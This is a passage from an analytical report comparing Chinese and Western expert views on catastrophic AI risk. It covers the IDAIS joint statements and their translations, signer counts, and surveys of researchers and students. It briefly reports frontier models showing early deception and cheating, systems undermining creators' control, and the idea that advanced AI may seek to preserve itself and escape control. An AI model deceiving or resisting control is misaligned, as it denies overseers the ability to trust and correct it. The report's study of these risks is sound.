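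They also made the most precise forecast of the series, that on current trends non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by April 2027. As evidence they pointed to AI systems that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They described biological misuse as "not far behind", citing systems that had gone in two years from well below PhD-level experts to beating them at tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

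For cyberattacks, they wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds above which a model must be tested and its release may be delayed. They wanted these to be legal requirements "rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted defenders to get early access to models so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. For biology, they asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and for developers to remove the most dangerous knowledge from training data. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

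New evidence is one explanation for the change. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that on 7 April Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The London meeting began ten days later. The scientists could hardly have ignored the news, and the line about operating systems and browsers probably refers to it.

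Anthropic's announcement is more likely to have sharpened London's theme than to have supplied it, because organisers choose a theme and invite people months ahead, and Chinese and Western experts were already discussing non-state misuse before April. In February, a Tsinghua centre discussed it in Munich with two Western organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and regular IDAIS signer, has directed the centre. The centre's papers on the subject came out in March in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

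The other explanation is that misuse by terrorists is easier to agree about. China's government had opposed it since October 2023, when the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) called for joint action against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal gangs. A government gives up nothing by agreeing that such groups should not have the tools its own hackers use. The Chinese text of the London statement even defines a non-state actor as one acting without government authorisation, which would exclude state-sponsored hackers.

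The London proposals fit this explanation too. In Venice the signers had imagined states verifying one another's claims and penalising those that fell short. In London they asked each leading country to build its own capacity to test models, and countries to share information about threats. Washington and Beijing would find this much easier to accept.

Still, the signers in London made some difficult demands. Mandatory tests and delayed releases would cost companies money, and the signers thought delays were particularly important for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Many Chinese companies release their models that way. People also disagree about the risk of misuse, and one of the Tsinghua papers is about differences in how they perceive it.

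New evidence also can't explain why loss of control slipped down the list, because the evidence for that risk had been growing too. About two months before the London meeting, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Frontier models had since shown early signs of deception and cheating, among other abilities. The regular signers had not lost interest either. On 30 April, eleven days after the London meeting, Xue Lan and Max Tegmark spoke in Washington at a public meeting on existential risks from AI, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

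New evidence therefore explains the urgency about cyberattacks, and ease of agreement probably explains the focus on terrorists and criminals. If so, the London statement is better evidence of which danger the scientists thought governments might act on this year than of which they fear most.

### What the Chinese versions say differently

The organisers publish each statement in English and Chinese. The two versions mostly match, but there are some differences, with the Chinese here translated literally:

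| Statement | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | AI "may pose an existential risk" | AI *will* pose an existential risk |
| Venice | Many experts believe human-level AI will arrive "imminently" | Many experts believe it will arrive *sooner* than in the coming decades |
| Venice | "Loss of human control or malicious use" | *Misuse or loss of control* |
| London | "Some damage is now likely" | Some damage is now *hard to avoid* |
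| London | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | *hundreds of billions* of dollars and *tens of millions* of lives |

The Oxford and London statements are slightly more alarming in Chinese than in English, apart from the dollar figures in the London statement. The Chinese versions are therefore not consistently milder, as they would be if someone had toned down the warnings for Chinese readers. The difference in the Oxford statement is also smaller than it looks, because "risk" already implies possibility, which makes the English wording a double hedge. The mismatched London figures look like a simple mistake in one language or the other. Nobody seems to have caught it, although Tsinghua published both versions on the same page.

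Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) also gives the Venice statement in both English and Chinese. The English says that many experts expect AI as intelligent as humans any day now, while the Chinese says only that many expect it earlier than some unspecified point in the next few decades. Chinese scientists disagree among themselves about timing, so a vaguer phrase may have been more comfortable, but it may also just be a loose translation. The Chinese is bolder about checking claims made by developers "and potentially other states", as the English summary puts it, because it omits "potentially".

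The titles and highlighted quotations also differ between the two languages. Concordia AI noted that the Beijing statement's English title mentions "red lines", while its Chinese title is the Beijing international consensus on AI *anquan*. For the Shanghai statement, the organisers' website highlights the sentence about systems undermining their creators' control in English, but in Chinese it highlights the aim of keeping advanced AI aligned with human values and under human control for the sake of human well-being. Someone who skims the English page therefore sees an accusation against existing systems instead of the goal highlighted in Chinese, which few officials would dispute.

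### Who signs

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signers of the first four statements with their employers. Counting people by where they work, and leaving out Chinese scientists at foreign universities, gives these figures:

| Meeting | All signers | Based in China | Of these, signing for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 4 |
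| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 9 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 33 | 12 | 4 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 8 |

The organisers' pages give conflicting lists of who signed the Venice statement. One list leaves out Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, and another includes both. The figures above count both as signers because Zhang was at the meeting as one of its founders. Without Zhang, the Chinese total for Venice would be 11.

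The 44 Chinese signatures on the first four statements come from 25 people. London adds at least two more signatures, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signers. Yao and Zhang are the only Chinese scientists who could have signed all five statements, because the other two who signed at Oxford did not sign in Shanghai.

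| Group | People | Signatures, first four meetings | Who they are (number of statements signed, if more than one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University scientists | 6 | 14 | Andrew Yao (4), Zhang Ya-Qin (4), Yang Yaodong (2), He Tianxing (2), Xu Wei, Pan Xudong |
| Laboratory heads | 3 | 6 | Zhang Hongjiang (3), Wang Zhongyuan (2), Huang Tiejun |
| Company staff | 6 | 7 | Tian Tian (2), Zhang Peng, Tang Jie, Li Hang, Tian Suning, Zhu Yibo |
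| Policy scholars | 4 | 8 | Fu Ying (3), Xue Lan (3), Gao Qiqi, Brian Tse |
| Researchers at state-backed institutes | 6 | 9 | Zeng Yi (3), Lu Chaochao (2), Yang Chao, Fu Jie, Wei Kai, Hu Naying |

Some people could go in two rows. Yao also runs institutes, and Tang Jie is both a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's chief scientist. The universities and the Beijing Academy of AI also depend on the state. Wei Kai and Hu Naying are the closest to government because they work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. The lists contain no serving Chinese minister or ministry official.

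The cumulative number of Chinese signers rose with each meeting, from 4 to 13, then 17, then 25. Later lists also include several younger researchers who build and study AI systems, such as Lu Chaochao at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yang Yaodong at Peking University. This is the best argument that agreement has spread beyond famous scientists.

The group of signatories has widened but kept only about half of its newcomers. Of the 13 people who first signed in Beijing or Venice, seven had signed again by Shanghai. Fourteen of the 25 signatories signed only once in the first four meetings. Six people (Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang, Zeng, Fu Ying and Xue) accounted for 20 of the 44 signatures.

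Who else signs depends a good deal on the host. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI signed when it co-hosted, but none signed in Shanghai. Of the eight newcomers in Shanghai, two had posts at the co-hosting institutes and two more were at Fudan University, which is also in the city. The number of Chinese signers was also highest at the two meetings in China, so part of the growth since Oxford is due to shorter travel.

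The signers aren't independent of one another either. Thirteen of the 25 come from three institutions: Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He Tianxing and Xu Wei both hold posts at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, and Yao is dean of both. An assistant professor's signature alongside his dean's is weaker evidence of agreement than the signature of a stranger from another university, though he may agree with every word. Several regulars also meet through CnAISDA, and researchers at the Carnegie Endowment name Fu Ying, Yao and Xue among its key figures.

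The Western side is similar. Only seven people of any nationality signed all of the first four statements: the four founders, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave. Five of the 33 Venice signers worked for the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI. Six people from Chinese companies signed, but only one employee of a leading American AI company did, Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Nobody signed from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek.

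The series is a small group that meets repeatedly and brings different guests each time. The regular members do agree with each other. Yao and Bengio have signed five statements together, which cover mechanisms and remedies as well as the existence of a risk. The guests' participation shows that there are worried researchers at a number of Chinese institutions. It can't show how common they are, because the organisers invited the guests to a meeting about extreme risks, and several of the younger ones work on AI safety professionally.

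### Two broader texts

Two larger international documents also have Chinese contributors, and people sometimes cite them together with the IDAIS statements as further proof of agreement.

The Singapore Consensus is a list of the problems in AI safety that researchers think most need work. Singapore's government gathered them to draw it up in April 2025 and again in May 2026. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin helped plan the first meeting, along with Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. The aim is to encourage governments and companies to invest in safety research so that it keeps up with the growth in AI's capabilities, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

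People who disagree about the odds of catastrophe can still want the same tests, so it is easier to agree on research than on red lines. The Singapore text is therefore weak evidence that Chinese and Western researchers are equally worried about catastrophe, though it is good evidence that they could work on the same problems.

Contributors to the International AI Safety Report, unlike signatories of a joint statement, don't have to agree. Bengio leads the report, the British government commissioned it, and more than 100 experts from over 30 countries worked on the 2026 edition, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are among the contributors. The report summarises research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, and makes no policy recommendations. An update to the *International AI Safety Report*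 (2025) carried a disclaimer that it did not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor.

When experts disagree, the writers record the disagreement instead of negotiating wording everyone can sign. For example, the law firm Wiggin quotes the 2026 edition as finding it plausible that progress by 2030 could "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". A scientist who thinks AGI is distant could accept that range as readily as one who expects it within a few years.

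## Surveys of AI researchers and students

Surveys count people who disagree, whereas open letters and joint statements record only those who agreed to sign. Surveys can also reach researchers who would not be invited to meetings like the one in Venice. At least three surveys of sizeable groups in China have covered advanced AI. Zeng Yi and his colleagues ran two of them, in 2021 and 2023, and Corvino and Li ran the third in 2024.

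In 2021, 68 per cent of respondents said that strong AI poses an existential risk, but in 2024 only 17 per cent of respondents to another survey agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so Chinese opinion probably didn't change that much in three years.

### Zeng and Sun's survey of 2021

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* reports a survey that Zeng and Sun ran from May to July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They distributed an anonymous online questionnaire of 13 questions through WeChat, China's main messaging app. Of the 1,032 people who gave valid answers, about 300 were from the AI field, with 14 per cent being AI scholars and 15 per cent working in AI development. The others came from other natural sciences (27 per cent), the humanities and social sciences (5 per cent) and other professions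 (38 per cent).

Most respondents thought that strong AI was achievable, and 77 per cent thought that it should be developed, yet 68 per cent said that it poses an existential risk. At least 46 per cent must therefore have both seen an existential risk and wanted strong AI to be developed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took a similar position when they signed the extinction statement while racing to build the systems it warns about.

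When asked to describe the risks in their own words, respondents to Zeng and Sun's survey most often worried that strong AI would be uncontrollable. They also often mentioned unemployment and a widening gap between rich and poor. But 69 per cent thought strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans, so many of those who saw an existential risk did not expect the worst.

The 68 per cent figure covers all respondents. People outside AI were more likely than people in the field to see an existential risk, so the share among the 300 AI scholars and developers must be below 68 per cent.

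Most respondents did not expect strong AI before 2050. That year was the most popular single answer, and "after 2120" came second. In total, 89 per cent thought strong AI would arrive at some point, including those who chose "after 2120", while the other 11 per cent or so did not. Corvino and Li misread this figure as meaning that about 90 per cent expected strong AI only after 2120, a mistake that the wording of Zeng and Sun's own summary makes easy to make.

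### The honoured scientists

Sixty-three respondents held fellowships or other honours from the Beijing Academy of AI or from one of three national associations for AI, computing and automation. They are the closest thing in these surveys to a sample of China's elite scientists. Of those who answered the question, 72.13 per cent said that strong AI poses a risk to human existence. That percentage matches 44 out of 61 people, so two seem to have skipped the question.

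With so few people, chance alone could move the result a good deal. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 61) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 61 to 83 per cent. The gap between these scientists and the whole sample, 72 per cent against 68, is well within that range and tells us nothing.

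But the formula assumes that Zeng and Sun drew the 61 at random from all of China's honoured scientists, and they did not. The four organisations passed on invitations, and some people accepted. If worried scientists were keener to answer than unworried ones, the result would be too high by an amount that the margin of error doesn't include. The size of the distortion depends on the two response rates:

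observed odds = true odds × (response rate of the worried ÷ response rate of the unworried)

Suppose that half of China's honoured scientists were worried, and that 8 per cent of the worried and 3 per cent of the unworried responded. About 73 per cent of respondents would then be worried. Having 6,100 respondents instead of 61 would shrink the margin of error to about one point, but the estimate would still be about 73 per cent.

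It is unclear how self-selection affected the result. Zeng is known for his warnings, which might have attracted people who share them. But a questionnaire about strong AI also attracts people who are excited by it, and 79 per cent of the honoured scientists wanted it developed. Sceptics who think their field is overhyped, or that strong AI is science fiction, had the least reason to reply and are probably the missing group. If so, the survey overstates both enthusiasm and worry.

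The honoured scientists did not expect strong AI soon. Zeng and Sun asked them which animal's level autonomous AI could reach by 2030. The most popular animal was the fruit fly, chosen by 21 per cent. Only three people chose humans, and 27 per cent thought AI would not be autonomous at all by then.

Even with these caveats, at least 44 honoured Chinese scientists said in 2021 that strong AI threatens human existence. They answered anonymously, with no foreign hosts to influence their answers. They outnumber the 25 people from China who signed the first four IDAIS statements, though the two groups may overlap. Their answers are also good evidence that the concern did not originate with the Western letters of 2023.

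### The April 2023 poll on the pause

Zeng's team ran its second poll in the week after the pause letter came out. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* reports that 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered by 4 April 2023. They split almost evenly three ways. A third favoured a pause, including about 27 per cent who supported the letter's pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 and another 6 per cent who wanted to pause all research on large models. 31 per cent were against a pause, and 30 per cent thought it would have no effect.

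The last group is hard to interpret because a person who thinks a pause would fail may share every fear in the letter or none of them. Some opponents and doubters called the letter a show and said nobody could really stop. Others thought large models were overrated and the fears meaningless.

People who worked on large models were the most opposed to the pause, at 46 per cent, unsurprisingly, since it would stop their projects. But 81 per cent of them wanted ethics, safety and governance frameworks to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Both percentages are consistent with a group of 70 people, so each has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 12 points before accounting for self-selection. Among everyone who opposed the pause, 83 per cent supported mandatory frameworks.

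This is decent evidence that Chinese engineers could reject a pause without rejecting rules, but weak evidence about their views on catastrophic risk. The question on frameworks does not mention extinction or loss of control, so someone who worried only about biased loan decisions could say yes. Overall support was also 91 per cent, so the answers don't reveal much about how respondents' fears differ.

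### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

In April 2024, Corvino and Li advertised their survey on "Treehole", online platforms that only current students of each university can use, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan. Payment attracts people with no special interest in AI, so the 1,028 students who responded are probably less self-selected than Zeng's WeChat respondents. However, they still chose to take part, and they are students rather than researchers.

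The students were optimistic about AI. Eighty per cent agreed that it would do more good than harm, and 7 per cent disagreed. Only 17 per cent agreed that machines could eventually threaten the human race, while 64 per cent disagreed. Forty-three per cent opposed a six-month pause and 35 per cent supported one, but 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. The large-model practitioners surveyed in 2023 had also shown little support for stopping and strong support for regulation.

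The survey also found that 61 per cent rejected the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Corvino and Li interpret this as showing that students believe safe AI requires the two countries to cooperate. That is the natural interpretation, but a student who thought AI would be unsafe with or without cooperation should also have rejected the statement.

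Students may also have answered cautiously. The answers were anonymous, but respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid. Corvino and Li point out that the answers on regulation and cooperation match the Chinese government's preferences. The answers on extinction are probably more reliable, because in 2024 the government had no obvious position on whether AI might cause human extinction.

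### Why the answers look so different

Much of the gap between 68 per cent and 17 per cent may come from a hidden "if". Zeng and Sun told their respondents that strong AI included superintelligence, and then asked whether such a thing poses an existential risk. One can say yes while doubting that anybody will ever build it. Corvino and Li asked about AI in general, so their students had to weigh both parts:

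chance of a threat = chance that such AI arrives × chance that it is a threat if it does

Only half of the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans. The other half had little reason to fear superintelligence, even if they believed it would be dangerous.

The students ranked AI as the least likely cause of human extinction, but they could still believe that it poses an existential risk. Suppose a student puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent from nuclear war, 4 per cent from a natural disaster, 3 per cent from climate change, 2 per cent from a pandemic and 1 per cent from AI. This student would rank AI last but still call it an existential risk, because even a 1 per cent chance of losing everyone is appalling. If all 1,028 students thought this way, researchers could accurately report either that all of them saw an existential risk from AI or that they ranked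 it last, depending on which question they were asked.

Conversely, a student who thinks human extinction is extremely unlikely might still rank AI as the top risk, at one in a million, because they put every other risk at one in a billion.

When Corvino and Li asked students which of AI's risks concerned them most, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy and ahead of misinformation and inequality. Yet the same students ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction. Quoting only one of these results could make the students sound either complacent or alarmed.

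The best Western comparison for these students is a survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, also conducted at an elite university in 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of them agreed with the extinction statement. But the Harvard students judged whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, while the Beijing students judged whether the threat was real, so the 40 per cent at Harvard and the 17 per cent in Beijing are not directly comparable. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes optimism among the Chinese public, and a 2022 Ipsos poll put that optimism at 78 per cent, against 35 per cent in the United States, but public attitudes are weak evidence of researchers' views.

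### What international surveys of researchers found

The survey usually used to gauge AI researchers' views is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They answered in October 2023, and so much has changed since then that their forecasts are out of date. They thought, for example, that machines had an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years sooner than a similar group had said in 2022.

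Researchers answered four slightly different questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. The median answer was 5 per cent on most versions and 10 per cent on the one about losing control of AI. Still, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. About 35 per cent said slower AI progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future than the current speed or a faster one. That is close to the third who supported a pause in Zeng's poll six months earlier, though slower progress is a milder measure than a pause.

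Scientific American suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Only 15 per cent of the people invited took part, so self-selection is the obvious possible cause, as it is in Zeng and Sun's survey. Unlike Zeng and Sun, Grace's team tried to measure it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk, and that 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. People who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction as the whole group, 5 per cent, so respondents who were already worried about AI can't account for the figure.

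*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a University College London survey from mid-2024. The survey asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI does what humans want and stays under their control. More people named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) and misinformation (9 per cent).

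O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. They also object to AI Impacts' approach of treating researchers as forecasters and asking them to put a number on extinction. They have a point about what occupies researchers, who seldom mention extinction when answering in their own words. But the two results are compatible, as the Beijing students' answers were, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. Comparing percentages across these surveys doesn't show whether Chinese respondents are more worried than others. Comparing the 3 per cent from London with the 68 per cent from China would make Chinese researchers seem over twenty times as worried, while comparing the 17 per cent of Beijing students with AI Impacts' 51 per cent would make the Chinese seem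 a third as worried.

A 2022 survey asked language researchers a question closer in form to Zeng and Sun's yes-or-no question. According to Grace and colleagues, 36 per cent of 327 people who had published at computational linguistics conferences agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is about half the Chinese figure, but the language researchers were asked only about the period to 2100 and were not told to assume superintelligence, while the Chinese respondents could take strong AI as given.

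Other recent surveys cover narrower questions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, polled 475 researchers for a study of the field's future, conducted between summer 2024 and spring 2025 according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77 per cent prioritised an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The first answer concerns how AGI might arrive, so researchers could give it whether or not they feared AGI.

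### Why experts disagree with one another

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their views on existential risk differ. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control.

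The least worried experts also tended to know the least about AI safety research. About 63 per cent of all respondents had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue some of the same aims, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts would help. That may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the survey doesn't show whether knowing more about it makes experts more worried.

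The respondents are also probably unrepresentative. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Still, safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Profession may well matter more than nationality, and a comparison of Chinese engineers with Western safety researchers would be bound to find a large difference. Nobody seems to have tested whether Chinese experts fall into the same two clusters.

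Some experts think catastrophic risks from AI are overstated but still worth concern. In Field's survey, 43 per cent of respondents agreed that these risks are generally overstated, while 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Where people studied and where they live

AI Impacts compared regions by where respondents took their first degree. An earlier version of its paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports a median estimate of the chance of extinction of 10 per cent among those who had studied in Asia and 5 per cent among those who had studied in North America or Europe. Respondents who had studied in Asia were also a little more hopeful, giving a median chance of 15 per cent to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10 per cent among those who had studied in North America.

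The gap between the medians of 10 and 5 per cent is weak evidence that the two groups differ. On a differently worded question, about extremely bad outcomes "such as human extinction", both groups had a median of 5 per cent. People also tend to choose round numbers when they guess at probabilities, and if nearly everyone near the middle says either 5 or 10, a few changed answers can double the median. The safest conclusion is that researchers educated in Asia were at least as worried as the others, which counts against the view that existential risk is a Western preoccupation.

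Self-selection probably doesn't explain this result. AI Impacts looked up details of people who had not responded and found that those with Asian first degrees were 84 per cent as likely to take part as the average person invited. Since this group's median estimates were higher, a balanced survey might have found slightly more concern.

The gap in when researchers expect human-level AI is larger and was found earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that in 2016, researchers with first degrees from China expected it in 28 years, and those with first degrees from the United States in 76. The 2022 and 2023 surveys again found that people with Asian degrees expected it sooner. Zeng and Sun, however, had found that Chinese scholars expected strong AI somewhat later than scholars abroad. Both findings may be right, because Zeng and Sun used a questionnaire on WeChat, while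 the other surveys sampled researchers who had published at top international conferences.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 540 AI researchers and asked where they came from and where they lived. Of the 265 who came from Asia, at least 63 per cent had moved away, since only 98 respondents lived there. If AI Impacts' respondents were similar, most of its "Asian" answers came from people working in places such as California or London, with Western colleagues and away from Chinese politics. Asia also includes India, Japan, South Korea and Iran, so AI Impacts' figure for respondents with Asian degrees is a very indirect measure of what researchers in China think.

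### How few respondents work in China

Surveys that record where respondents live include few people in China. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) reports that 21 of the 524 machine-learning researchers in a 2019 survey lived there. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses the same survey to compare researchers' trust in governments, armies and companies by where they had studied, and some of its results for those who studied in China are based on 22 people. In a sample of that size, a result of 50% has a margin of error of 21 percentage points either way.

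The newest large study probably has the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no extra precautions. They gave the highest chance, 21.5 per cent, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

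The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died, which makes those numbers higher relative to the others. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than other experts. About 79 per cent of the experts were from Europe or North America, so only about a fifth were from China and the rest of the world combined. The study's co-authors, many of whom were also on its panel, include Brian Tse and Tianxing He, who is apparently He Tianxing of Tsinghua. Both had already signed IDAIS statements, so some of the Chinese responses may have come from people whose views were already on record.

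| Survey | When | Respondents | From China or Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skilled and Mobile* | September–October 2019 | 524 | 21 living in China |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | Compared by place of first degree |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | About 300 working in China |
| AAAI (2025) | 2024–25 | 475 | About 95 in Asia |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 | No figure, but 79 per cent from Europe or North America |

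### The missing comparison

None of these studies reports how comparable samples of researchers in China and the West each answered the same question about catastrophic risk. A brief search in Chinese and English found no survey of researchers in China from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist.

Convergence is even harder to show, because it requires comparing the two groups at two different times. AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The share of researchers giving at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, the year the famous warnings appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes from the ninth survey in a series, so it can also track opinion over time. The three Chinese surveys asked different questions of different kinds of people, so the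 drop from 68 to 17 per cent does not establish a trend.

The London survey came closest to a fair comparison. Everyone answered the same questions in the same month. Of those who named a country, about 8 per cent (roughly 300 people) worked in China and 25 per cent (roughly 940) in the United States. Groups of that size are large enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. One question, on whether AGI is inevitable, split respondents almost evenly, with 51 per cent saying yes. O'Donovan and colleagues do not give separate results for China.

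The survey was in English and went to people who had posted papers in English, so it would miss researchers who work mainly in Chinese. The headline question would also be of little use, because if 3 per cent of the 300 named existential risk as their greatest worry, that would be only nine people.

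## What Chinese scientists and company leaders say at home

Few surveys reach researchers who work in China, but many senior Chinese scientists and executives have talked about AI at length in Chinese to Chinese audiences. Their speeches can show why they hold their views, but not how common those views are. The speeches are also a useful check on the joint statements, in which a sceptic might suspect Chinese scientists of telling foreigners what they want to hear.

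### How to read speech under political limits

Logogram is not convinced that the remarks it collects are propaganda to reassure foreigners, because hardly any foreigners would have seen them. Most appeared in Chinese on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches that were given to exclusively Chinese audiences and not promoted in English.

Prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting the Party, and some repeat messages that officials have told them to promote. Logogram thinks they still have considerable leeway on subjects where the leadership has not made up its mind, so what they say about those subjects is some evidence of what they believe.

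Chinese writers and editors seem to have treated catastrophic AI risk as an acceptable subject, judging by what they kept and cut when covering Western essays. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. About 85 per cent took no position on the essays, and Duff found many of the summaries urgent and credible. But only 43 per cent mentioned the rivalry between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial outlet translated almost all of an essay by Dario Amodei but left out the paragraph that named the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities". Duff thinks writers and editors most likely made these cuts on their own initiative.

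*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a viral September 2026 post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu wrote freely about AI with superhuman abilities and broke off only while describing a prosperous communist future, because he worried that the censors would block the passage.

Chinese scientists therefore seem fairly free to warn of extinction and equally free to call the idea silly. But we can infer almost nothing from their silence about how their own government might misuse AI.

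Speeches may also overstate experts' concern about AI, because some speakers may have other motives. Logogram finds it plausible that some experts talk about AI safety mainly to join a global class of visionaries, especially those who took up the subject recently and have little of substance to say. Some also have a commercial interest. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who often warns that AI is hard to control, is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells ways to safeguard AI systems.

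### Six scientists

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, has been writing about machines that surpass people since 2015. That year he argued that there was no fundamental obstacle to a "superbrain". He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humans, but said it remained to be seen whether humans would meet angels or devils. He has consistently forecast AGI for around 2045. In 2024 he said that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can do, orders of magnitude faster, and wondered what would be left for humans.

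Huang now prefers stronger defences to slower development. When an interviewer asked in 2025 whether safety and capability conflicted, he replied that one shouldn't blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness but should build a stronger shield. But he had signed the pause letter two years earlier, and in the same interview he credited it with delaying GPT-5. Logogram finds that implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. His two positions are compatible if a pause gives safety work time to catch up, but a pause would still interrupt capability development.

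Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots were about as intelligent as humans. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about how hard it is to control neural networks, and the harm he had in mind was fraud with faked video and audio. At the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons.

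Zhang has also warned that if machines become more intelligent than humans, "we will lose control over them". He sees a built-in tension between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to be intelligent at all. He expects "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". This sounds unlike most Western safety research, where the danger usually doesn't depend on consciousness. Logogram thinks he probably means a system that has long-term goals, understands its own situation and can plan strategically, in which case he and his Western colleagues differ mostly in vocabulary.

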